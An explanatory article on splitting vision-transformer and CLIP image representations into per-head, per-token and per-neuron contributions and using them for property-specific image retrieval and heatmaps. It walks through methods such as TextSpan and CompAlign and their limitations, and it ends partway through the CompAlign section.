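# Using interpretable components of vision transformers for image retrieval and saliency maps

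## Vision transformers, CLIP and the two uses of their components

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Other programs then use the vector instead of the pixels to classify the image, find similar images or, with some models, match the image to a sentence. A hundred or more components inside the network each produce a vector, and the output is the sum of these vectors, apart from some rescaling at the end.

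Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in one shared space. They split its image representation into the contributions of the model's components and found that some components carry mainly one aspect of an image, such as its colours or its location. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to models that do not link images to text. Both groups used the components to search a collection of images for one property at a time and to map which patches of an image contribute to its match with a given description.

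### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first widely used vision transformer, which applies the transformer, a design from language processing, to pieces of an image instead of words. For example, the model cuts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector of the model's working width (also 768 in the "Base" size). The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid, because the later layers would otherwise have no information about where the patch came from. The resulting vector, which represents the patch inside the model, is called a token.

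The model adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it initially holds no information about the particular image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its role as aggregating information from the entire sequence. At the end, the model takes its output from the class token and discards the other tokens, so a patch can affect the output only if some layer moves information from it into the class token.

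Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads, 12 in the Base size. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) describes what a head computes. For every token, the head makes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of one token's query with every token's key (multiply the numbers pairwise, then add) and turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Its output for that token is the weighted average of all the values. For the class token of the example photograph, each head therefore has 197 weights, one per token. A linear map brings the heads' outputs back to full width. Because the map is linear, the layer's output is a sum with one term per head.

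An MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the heads. It consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. The first map expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second reduces it back to 768. The MLP processes each token separately, so it can transform information already in the class token but cannot add information from the patches.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues write one layer, number ℓ, as two steps:

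$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here z stands for the tokens, MSA (multi-head self-attention) for all the heads of the layer together, and LN for layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales each token. The plus sign matters most for what follows, because it means that each step adds to the tokens instead of overwriting them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the 12 layers of the Base model, the class token holds its starting vector plus 144 additions from attention heads and 12 from MLPs. The Large model has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total.

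A component here is an attention head or an MLP layer, and its contribution is the vector it adds to the final image representation. A component also affects the output indirectly, because later layers take the running total as their input. Its direct effect is only what the component itself adds to the output.

### CLIP space and cosine similarity

People can't interpret a vector of 768 numbers by reading it, but CLIP makes it possible to compare such vectors with words. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them. Three of the eight image encoders they trained were vision transformers, and the other five were ResNets, an older convolutional design. A final linear map takes each encoder's output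 into a common space, called CLIP space.

The model is trained to match images with their texts. For a batch of N images and their N texts, it computes a similarity score for each of the N² possible pairs. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which give more than a billion wrong pairs per step. They had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but switched to matching because it taught the model to recognise objects with much less computation.

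The score is cosine similarity, which measures how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the inner product and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. Suppose that CLIP space had only two dimensions, and that the first tracked stripes and the second beaches. A photograph of a striped towel on the sand might then lie at (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The text "striped pattern" lies at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1), so the photograph scores 3/5 = 0.6 with the first and 4/5 = 0.8 with the second. Doubling the photograph's vector to (6, 8) changes neither score, because the score depends only on direction. Scores range from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for the same direction. Real CLIP space has several hundred dimensions (768 in the Large model that Gandelsman and colleagues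 analysed), and there is no reason to expect any single one to correspond to stripes.

The same score lets CLIP classify images without further training. One writes a sentence for each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the class whose sentence scores highest with the image. This is called zero-shot classification. When researchers disable parts of CLIP, they usually measure the effect by the change in zero-shot accuracy.

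### Models without a text encoder

Many vision transformers learn from images alone or from class labels, and have no text encoder to go with them. Balasubramanian and colleagues studied five such families alongside CLIP:

- DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, has the same architecture as the Base model above and learns from the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.
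- DINO, from Caron and colleagues, uses ImageNet without the labels. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same picture, and the teacher is a running average of the student's own weights.
- DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) describe in *DINOv2*, adds a second task, in which the student must match the teacher on patches hidden from the student, and a curated set of 142 million images.
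- Swin, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) present in *Swin Transformer*, computes attention only inside small windows, shifts the windows from one layer to the next, and merges neighbouring tokens as it goes. It has no class token and averages the final tokens instead.
- MaxViT, from Tu, Talebi and colleagues (2022), in *MaxViT*, combines convolution, attention within local blocks and attention across a sparse grid that spans the whole image. It too pools its tokens at the end.

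The Swin and MaxViT models that Balasubramanian and colleagues studied were trained on ImageNet labels, as DeiT was. DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 have the same running sum in the class token as already described, and only their training differs. Swin and MaxViT also merge or pool tokens between layers, so working out what an early component adds to the output takes more bookkeeping.

Oquab and colleagues deliberately trained DINOv2 without text. They argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model that learns from them may miss finer detail. Without a text encoder, however, DINOv2 as first released can't be used to compare a typed word with an image. In *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues trained a text encoder to fit DINOv2 while keeping DINOv2's own weights fixed. Its larger successor, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), also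 has a text-aligned version, and *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds on it to label image regions from text.

This is of limited help with components, because Jose and colleagues add two new transformer layers on top of the fixed model and match the output of those layers to text. A head inside DINOv2 still contributes to the fixed model's original output, beneath the new layers, where the text encoder does not apply directly. Its contribution must still be mapped into a space shared with text, which Balasubramanian and colleagues do with a set of linear maps into CLIP space.

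Siméoni and colleagues mention two newer models related to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which were trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, over 100 times CLIP's 400 million. The two founding papers on components used neither model.

### Retrieval and heatmaps

Retrieval means ranking a collection of images by their similarity to a query, which can be text or an example image. Ordinary image search uses the whole image representation, while the component version restricts the search to one property. A property is a general aspect of an image, such as pattern, and a property value is a specific case, such as "striped pattern". Balasubramanian and colleagues use eight properties (colour, texture, animal, person, location, pattern, shape and fabric) with four to seven values for each. For location, the values are sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. They say they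 chose the lists arbitrarily.

The striped towel shows why the whole vector is poorly suited to searching by one property. Suppose the collection holds a striped shirt in a wardrobe, at (4, 0), and a plain parasol on a beach, at (0, 4). With the towel at (3, 4) as the query, the shirt scores 0.6 and the parasol 0.8, so a user looking for more stripes gets the parasol. The vector mixes all the properties of the picture, and the similarity score doesn't reflect which of them the user cares about. In this toy example, one could drop the second coordinate. In a real model, no single coordinate isolates the property, but the hope is that some group of components comes close enough. Images could then be compared using only the sum of that group's contributions.

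The case for choosing components is stronger when the query is an example image than when it is text. A text query such as "striped pattern" already names what the user wants, and a search with the whole CLIP vector can use that description. For text queries, choosing components is worthwhile only if it gives better results than this plain search.

A heatmap scores each token by its importance to a chosen text or class. For the example photograph, the scores form a 14 × 14 grid, which software enlarges and lays over the picture as colours. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so its contribution splits into one piece per token. Each token's score is the inner product of its piece with the text's vector. The sign of the score shows whether the token counts towards or against the text.

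A bright square in such a map shows which token the head drew on, but it does not establish that the pixels under the square are responsible. A token in the tenth layer has been through nine rounds of attention and may hold information from anywhere in the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that the tokens in their sums are the inputs of a component, not pieces of the original image.

Heatmaps, usually called saliency maps, are much older than this work. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that the usual maps do not relate a prediction to the model's internal mechanisms, and they cite evidence that such maps are often unreliable. Gandelsman and colleagues add that a map of positions cannot show how an attribute without a position, such as an object's size, affects the output. This second objection seems to apply equally to component heatmaps, which also map positions. But component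 heatmaps do provide a separate map for each head, so one can tell which part of the model was responsible for the output.

### How far a component has a role

The two founding papers differ on how to describe a component. Gandelsman and colleagues attach short texts to each attention head in the last four layers of CLIP. When a head's texts centre on one property, they name the head after it, for example "colors" or "counting". Other heads are hard to name, which the paper lists among its limitations. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, one component often carries several properties and one property is often spread over many components. They therefore score every pairing of component and property instead of naming components. To find stripes, one then takes the components that score highest for "pattern", however many there are.

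*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends the method beyond transformers. It applies a similar split to CLIP's ResNet encoders, which end in an attention layer, and further divides each head's contribution among individual neurons.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about components rest on several kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap marks what the model's output depends on. A heatmap that traces a duck perfectly would score well against hand-drawn outlines, but it would lack faithfulness if the model's answer depended on the water behind the duck. Similarly, a striking row of retrieved images shows that a search can succeed, but not how often it does.

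| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Write the output as a sum and work through the algebra | Do the contributions add up to the image representation? |
| Ablation | Replace a component's contribution with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) and measure what the model loses | Does the task depend on this component's direct effect? |
| Retrieval examples | Show the top few images for selected queries | Can the search work at all? |
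| Retrieval benchmarks | Score the rankings on a collection with labels | How often does it work, and does it beat the whole vector? |
| Comparison with object outlines | Check the heatmap against outlines of the object | Does the heatmap fall on the thing that the text names? |
| Perturbation tests | Remove or alter the patches that the heatmap ranks highest and run the model again | Does the output depend on those patches? |

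## Splitting an image representation into contributions

The output of a vision transformer is a running sum, so one can list the terms the model added and compare them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out this decomposition for language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to CLIP. The derivation takes three steps of algebra and an adjustment for layer normalisation.

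### From layers to heads and tokens

Suppose that a model has only two layers. The class token starts as a vector z. The heads of the first layer add a₁ to it and the first MLP adds m₁, then the second layer adds a₂ and m₂. The class token ends as z + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂. CLIP multiplies this vector by a matrix P, its final linear map into CLIP space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the output is Pz + Pa₁ + Pm₁ + Pa₂ + Pm₂. For a model with L layers, the same step gives

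$$M(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{cls}$$

Here M(I) is the representation of image I, Z⁰ denotes the initial tokens, and the subscript "cls" marks what goes into the class token.

Each MSA term still lumps together all the heads of a layer. Programs usually stack the heads' result vectors into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix, which is fast but hides the sum. Elhage and colleagues cut the output matrix into blocks, one per head. With two heads:

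$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r_1\\ r_2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r_1\\ r_2\end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2$$

So each head adds its own vector, independently of the other heads in its layer.

The third step splits a head among the tokens. A head's result is a weighted average of values, and each value is a token multiplied by the head's value matrix. One can merge the value matrix and the head's block of the output matrix into a single value-output matrix, W_VO. The contribution of token i through head h of layer l is then

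$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where α is the attention weight that the class token gives to token i, and z is that token as it enters the layer.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, compare the attention weights to a router because they set how much information flows from a patch, such as one showing an apple, to the class token. The value-output matrix determines what information flows, such as the apple's redness. This matrix is the same for every image. In the Large CLIP model it has rank 64, so a head can write in at most 64 independent directions across all images.

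Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, use the formula unchanged on a Large model that cuts each image into 256 patches. With the class token there are 257 tokens, so the model's 384 heads give 384 × 257 = 98,688 attention terms for a single image. Nobody reads that many vectors one by one, so researchers add them up in groups. Summing over tokens gives the contribution of each head, and summing over layers and heads gives the contribution of each token:

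$$c_{head}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} \qquad\qquad c_{token}^{i} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{i,l,h}$$

Retrieval with selected components uses the head sums, while heatmaps use the token sums. A heatmap for a single head uses that head's unsummed terms.

Gandelsman and colleagues write that the image representation equals the sum of the token contributions, though that sum omits the MLP terms and the class token's starting vector. They leave out the MLPs because these had little direct effect in their ablations, and the starting vector is the same for every image. One of the 257 tokens is the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. They drop its term from the heatmaps because it also had little direct effect in their ablations.

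### A toy example with two heads and two patches

Suppose CLIP space has two dimensions, the text "striped pattern" lies at (1, 0), and a model has two heads that attend to two patches. A contribution's score with this text is their inner product, which here is the contribution's first coordinate.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum over patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.0) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.7 |
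| Head B | (0.0, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.2 |
| Sum over heads | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.8) | |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.3 | | 0.9 |

The row totals are 0.7 for head A and 0.2 for head B, and the column totals are 0.6 for patch 1 and 0.3 for patch 2. Both sets of totals divide the same overall score of 0.9, so it makes no sense to add a head's score to a patch's score. With another text at (0, 1), head B would have the higher head score, 0.7, and patch 2 the higher patch score, 0.5, although nothing inside the model has changed.

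CLIP compares images and texts by cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the image vector. The length of (0.9, 0.8) is about 1.20, so its cosine with the text is about 0.75. Dividing each head's contribution by the same 1.20 gives 0.58 for head A and 0.17 for head B, which add up to the image's cosine. Cosines computed separately for each head do not. Head A points in almost the same direction as the text and has a cosine of 0.99, while head B has 0.27, so their sum exceeds 1, the largest possible cosine. A small contribution can have a high cosine, so it matters which measure a researcher reports.

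### Making layer normalisation linear

The algebra above skips an operation. Many versions of CLIP apply layer normalisation to the class token just before the matrix P:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Because μ and σ depend on the whole of x, normalising two vectors separately and adding the results doesn't give the same answer as normalising their sum.

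Gandelsman and colleagues avoid this problem by running the image through the model, recording μ and σ, and treating them as constants. Layer normalisation then only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds a fixed vector. They absorb the multiplication into P and divide the fixed vector equally among the attention terms.

For example, let the class token be the sum of two contributions, a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (0, 0, 4, 4), with γ = 1 and with β and ε at zero. The sum is (1, 1, 5, 5), so μ = 3 and σ = 2, and the normalised output is (−1, −1, 1, 1). With μ and σ fixed, each contribution gives up half of the mean, 1.5, and then shrinks by a factor of 2:

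- a becomes (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)
- b becomes (−0.75, −0.75, 1.25, 1.25)

The two add up to (−1, −1, 1, 1), as they should. However, the equal division is a convention, and other divisions can give the same total. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is already a linear operation and that only the division by σ is not. One could therefore subtract each contribution's own mean from it, so that a becomes zero and b becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). Then a contributes nothing, which seems more sensible, since layer normalisation removes that vector.

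Division by σ doesn't affect which head contributes most to an image, because all parts of that image's representation are divided by the same σ. But σ differs between images, so a head that adds the same vector to two class tokens can contribute more to one image than to the other.

Vision transformers also normalise the tokens before every attention layer and MLP. This changes little, because the sum uses only the layers' outputs. The formula for c uses the normalised token in place of z. Gentile and colleagues simplify further by folding each normalisation's learned parameters into the neighbouring matrices.

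### RepDecompose and other architectures

In DeiT and CLIP, whatever a head adds to the class token stays there until the final normalisation. Swin and MaxViT merge or pool tokens, so an early head's addition passes through several more linear maps before it reaches the output. One could redo the derivation by hand for each design, but the models often don't compute the necessary vectors separately.

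Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the job with an algorithm called RepDecompose. When a neural network runs, the software can record a computation graph, which lists every operation and the operations that supplied its inputs. RepDecompose starts at the final image representation and walks this graph backwards. What it does depends on the operation it meets:

- At an addition, it follows both inputs and collects the pieces from each.
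- At a linear map, it first splits the input into pieces and then applies the map to every piece. It divides any constant that the map adds equally among them.
- At an operation that sums over tokens or joins the heads together, it keeps the terms apart instead of summing them.
- At a non-linear operation, it stops and returns the vector found there as one piece.

At each step, the pieces add up to the vector that the algorithm split. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a single block as an example. The algorithm treats the final normalisation as linear, as described above, and reaches the addition where the MLP joins the running total. On the MLP side, it goes back through one linear map and stops at the non-linear function in the middle of the MLP. On the attention side, it goes back through the output matrix and separates the heads, then the tokens within each head. It stops at the attention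 weights, which come from a non-linear function, and keeps them as fixed numbers.

The algorithm would then continue from the values into the tokens and from there into all the earlier layers. It would also return terms for one component acting through another, and the number of these terms grows very quickly. Balasubramanian and colleagues prevent this by cutting the graph at the input of every component, so the algorithm returns only direct contributions.

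For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, the decomposition covers only the last ten layers, counting attention and MLPs separately. Five attention layers of 12 heads each and five MLPs give 65 components, and everything earlier goes into a single leftover vector. Swin gives 134 components and MaxViT 156. MaxViT's convolutional blocks stay whole, even where a finer split might be possible, so a heatmap can't trace such a block's contribution back to individual tokens.

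The method requires a path of linear operations from each component to the output, which CLIP's ResNet encoders lack. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* explains that these encoders apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, after every addition. If one layer adds 3 and another adds −2, the ReLU outputs 1, but applied to each separately it would output 3 and 0, which sum to 3. The output therefore can't be split exactly into a sum over all layers, so the paper splits only the last convolutional block and the attention layer that follows it.

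### Direct and indirect effects

In the toy example, head A has a direct effect of 0.7 on the score. Removing the head would not necessarily lower the score by 0.7, because later components would receive a different input and add different vectors. The change they make in response is the indirect effect. The total effect is the change in the output when one removes a component and lets the rest of the model run, so it combines the direct and indirect effects.

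Research on language models shows that the difference can be large. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the score of the correct word. If replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3, which researchers call self-repair. The loss can also exceed the direct effect if later components work worse without the head.

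*The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured how later layers respond when a layer is removed. It ablated each layer of a language model in turn, for 1,209 prompts, and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. The decomposition supplies the direct effects before and after each ablation.

Some of the repair may come from layer normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits Rushing and Nanda with tracing self-repair partly to that source. Plausibly, removing a large contribution reduces σ, so the model scales up whatever remains. A calculation that keeps σ fixed omits this effect.

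The difference between a component's direct and total effects depends partly on its position in the network. Only that layer's MLP and the final normalisation come after a head in the last layer, so few later computations can change when the head is removed. A head in the middle of the network has many layers after it, so its direct effect may be a small part of its total effect.

### The second-order effect of a neuron

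Direct effects are especially misleading for the neurons inside an MLP. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the MLP's wide middle layer, after the non-linear function. The Base-size model has 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads. When a neuron has activation p on a token, it adds p · w to that token, where w is the neuron's own vector, fixed after training.

Suppose a neuron is active on patches that show a beak. It adds its vector to the tokens of those patches, but the model discards these tokens at the end, so the neuron's direct effect is zero unless it is also active on the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues found in 2023 that even in the class token, the direct contributions of the MLPs hardly vary from image to image, so CLIP's neurons seem to do almost nothing if we consider only their direct effects.

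What the beak neuron adds reaches the output when a later head moves it into the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, derive this route from the formula for attention. A token that enters a later layer l′ is a sum, and one of its terms is p · w. Head h of that layer multiplies the whole token by its attention weight and its value-output matrix, and P follows. The neuron's share of the result is therefore α · p · P W_VO w. Adding this up over all later layers, their heads and all tokens gives the second-order effect:

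$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right)$$

The first bracket depends on the image and is large when the neuron is active on a token that the later head attends to. The second bracket is a fixed direction in CLIP space for each neuron and head pair, apart from the adjustments for layer normalisation.

Suppose there is one later head, and the fixed direction is (0.5, 0.1). The neuron has activation 2 on patch 1 and 0.5 on patch 2, and the head gives these patches weights of 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. The second-order effect is therefore 0.8 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.4, 0.08), and its score with a text at (1, 0) is 0.4. If the neuron is inactive on the class token, its direct effect on the same score is 0.

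The later heads' contributions to the image representation already include the second-order effects. The original sum includes this 0.4 in the later head's contribution, and the new formula assigns it to the neuron, one step further back. Adding it to the head's contribution would count it twice.

One could instead measure a neuron's total effect by replacing its activation with an average and running the remaining layers. Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two approaches for all the neurons in layer 9 of a Base-size CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. Replacing the activations left an ImageNet accuracy of 52.3%, while replacing the second-order effects left 29.6%. They attribute the gap to self-repair, because many neurons encode the same concept and the remaining ones compensate for those removed. Replacing second-order effects changes only terms in the final sum and leaves the later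 layers' computation unchanged, so the 29.6% shows how much of the useful output these effects carry. The 52.3% better indicates how the model would perform without the neurons.

The formula also keeps the attention weights fixed, so it misses neurons that work by changing where later heads attend. It omits effects that pass through later MLPs too. Elhage and colleagues note that the algebra can't continue through an MLP as it does through attention, because the MLP has a non-linear function in the middle.

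### What an exact sum leaves open

For a given image, the parts add up to the image representation exactly, apart from rounding errors, if one includes every term and takes the attention weights, μ and σ from the same run. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any image and even for a badly trained model. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that the individual parts are meaningful.

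Elhage and colleagues describe the running total as having a deeply linear structure. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that it is additive but not linear in any sense that is much use to researchers. If one adds a vector v to the running total halfway through the network, the output doesn't simply change by v, because every later layer now computes something different. The note also points out that one can write any neural network as a sum over its layers by giving the last layer a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, so the existence of an exact sum doesn't show that its parts are meaningful. The objection seems right, though the sum is still exact. Whether a head's contribution tracks colour or location has to be tested, and a method that relies on it has to be judged by its results.

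According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the split over tokens is local only if each token holds information from its own patch alone. Ordinary vision transformers meet this condition only at the first layer. In the toy example, patch 1 scored 0.6 and patch 2 scored 0.3. If an earlier layer had copied information from patch 2 into token 1, and that information accounted for 0.15 of token 1's score, both patches would score 0.45 when traced back to the image. Checking the sum over tokens would not reveal this, since the sum is correct in either case.

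Experiments suggest that such mixing is common. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers intervened on the tokens covering a chart's data points. At the earliest layer of the vision encoder, the intervention succeeded every time in all tasks and models, so those tokens still held all the information relevant to the task. In deeper layers, the information tended to spread to more and more of the other tokens. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a design for classifying medical images, addresses this with a module that maps the final tokens' scores back to the input patches. The decomposition of CLIP has no such step, and the heads with the largest direct effects are in its last four layers, where the tokens have had the most opportunity to mix.

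## Naming components with text

The decomposition yields exact vectors, but we can't tell from a vector alone whether it encodes colour or location. CLIP places texts in the same space as its heads' contributions, so Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the texts that best match how each head's output changes from image to image. Later researchers have mostly kept the idea behind their algorithm, TextSpan, but changed the texts, the source of the vectors, or the model.

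### How TextSpan chooses its texts

TextSpan takes a pool of candidate descriptions and one head's contributions to many images. It first projects the text vectors into the space that the head's outputs span, because the rest of a text vector can't match anything the head writes. It then builds a list of names:

1. Take the inner product of each description's vector with the head's contribution to each image, so that every description has one score per image.
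2. Choose the description whose scores vary most between images.
3. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and from all the other text vectors.
4. Return to step 1, and stop after m descriptions.

The goal is a set T of m descriptions with the highest explained variance,

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{avg})\right\|^2$$

where K is the number of images, c_k is the head's contribution to image k, c_avg is the average contribution, and Proj keeps only the part of a vector that the chosen texts can express. If any direction would do, principal component analysis would find the best set exactly. With a fixed pool there is no such formula, so TextSpan picks one text at a time and never revisits a choice.

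Suppose that a head contributes (4, 1), (0, 1), (4, 3) and (0, 3) to four images. The pool holds "striped pattern" at (1, 0), "beach" at (0, 1) and "striped deckchair" at (0.8, 0.6). The scores with "striped pattern" are 4, 0, 4 and 0, which have a variance of 4. "Striped deckchair" has a variance of 2.92 and "beach" a variance of 1, so TextSpan picks "striped pattern" first. Removing that direction leaves contributions of (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 3) and shortens "striped deckchair" to (0, 0.6). "Beach" still has a variance of 1, while "striped deckchair" now has 0.36, so TextSpan picks "beach" second.

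TextSpan chooses texts by how much the head's output varies across images, so adding another (0, 100) to every image would leave the list unchanged. Variance also ignores sign, so a text can make the list because some images have strongly negative scores for it. From the second round on, TextSpan compares only what remains of each sentence's embedding after removing the earlier choices, so by the fifth text, the part that matched may be far from what a reader takes the sentence to mean.

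Gandelsman and colleagues built the pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for short, generic image characteristics, and then for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head's names can come only from this pool, so a list of five is easier to fill for a colour head than for a head whose property is described by only one or two sentences.

### Heads with and without a theme

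Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of the Large CLIP model. Here are six of the heads, with the texts shortened:

| Head | First five texts | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval; rectangular object; sphere | shapes |
| Layer 22, head 11 | charcoal gray; sepia photograph; white backdrop; black and white; red | colours |
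| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; number 3; number 10; fifteen | counting |
| Layer 21, head 4 | dogs; a bridge; the letter R; dramatic skies; castle walls | none |
| Layer 23, head 9 | cathedral; reptile close-up; seagull; clover; space exploration | none |
| Layer 23, head 11 | the letter N; the letter J; serendipitous discovery; a fin; unusual angle | unclear |

The first three lists are strikingly consistent, given that the algorithm had thousands of sentences to choose from and no instruction to keep to one subject. But a head with a clear theme may not be the only one that represents that property. Colour also fills most of the list for heads 0 and 9 of layer 21 and head 10 of layer 22. Head 11 of layer 22 has mostly greys and faded tones, while head 10 has yellow, orange, green and pink, so the two may represent different ranges of colour. Removing only the head named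 "colors" would leave much of the colour information in place.

Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations for the heads without a theme. The head may have no coherent property, the pool may lack the right sentences, or several heads may have a clear role only when their outputs are added together. TextSpan handles one head at a time, so it can't detect the last case.

A head may also do several things. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, showed that TextSpan is closely related to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that approximates many signals with a few items from a fixed dictionary. They then tested how much of a head's role lies in its first principal direction, the one along which its output varies most, by comparing five texts found for this direction alone with TextSpan's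 five for the whole head. The two lists were very similar for head 8 of layer 22, whose TextSpan texts are five letters of the alphabet, but they differed substantially for other heads, which suggests that those heads' roles involve several directions.

In the late layers of the large models measured, the first principal direction accounts for about 10% of a head's variance on average. No later direction can account for more than the first, so five texts explain at most about half of the variance in a typical late head. A short list of texts can therefore seem coherent and still leave out much of what the head does.

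### What the reconstruction test can show

To check that the texts capture what matters in the heads' outputs, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all 64 heads at once, projecting each onto that head's texts. They also set the contributions of the MLPs and the earlier attention layers to their averages. With 60 texts per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. Part of this 2.48-point loss comes from the averaging rather than the projection onto texts.

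I would be easy to read too much into this number.

The output of each head in this model spans at most 64 dimensions, and TextSpan first projects the texts into that space. Any 60 independent vectors there cover all but about four of the dimensions, regardless of what the texts mean, so a good result was almost guaranteed. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the step as a reduction from 768 dimensions to 60, but it is fairer to call it a reduction from 64 to 60.

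Gandelsman and colleagues tested lists of 10 to 60 texts per head, and at every length their sentences gave higher accuracy than the 3,498 most common English words or 3,498 random vectors. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote for the individual ImageNet classes, needed fewer texts per head to reach a given accuracy, though at 60 texts the two pools gave about the same accuracy. So the descriptions do point along directions that matter for classification, and the choice of pool makes a difference when the list is short.

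Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that each name is right. In the toy example, "striped pattern" and "beach" span the same plane as "striped deckchair" and "beach". Projecting the head's output onto either pair returns the same vectors, and so the same accuracy, yet the first pair suggests a head for patterns and the second a head for beach furniture. The test evaluates the space that the texts span together, and many different lists span the same space.

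Looking at images is a more direct way to check individual names. For three randomly chosen heads, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the three images that scored highest with each of the top ten texts. In most cases, the images fitted the text. This supports the names for those heads, but only for the highest-scoring images, and the researchers judged the fit by eye.

### CompAlign: names for models without a text encoder

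A head in DeiT writes into DeiT's own output space, where an inner product with a CLIP text vector means nothing. One could train a single linear map from DeiT's final representation to CLIP's and apply it to every contribution. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead train a separate linear map for each component, with a method they call CompAlign. If c_i is the contribution of component i and f_i its map, the mapped contributions should add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's representation of the same image:

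$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{CLIP}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\|f_i^{T} f_i - I\right\|_F$$

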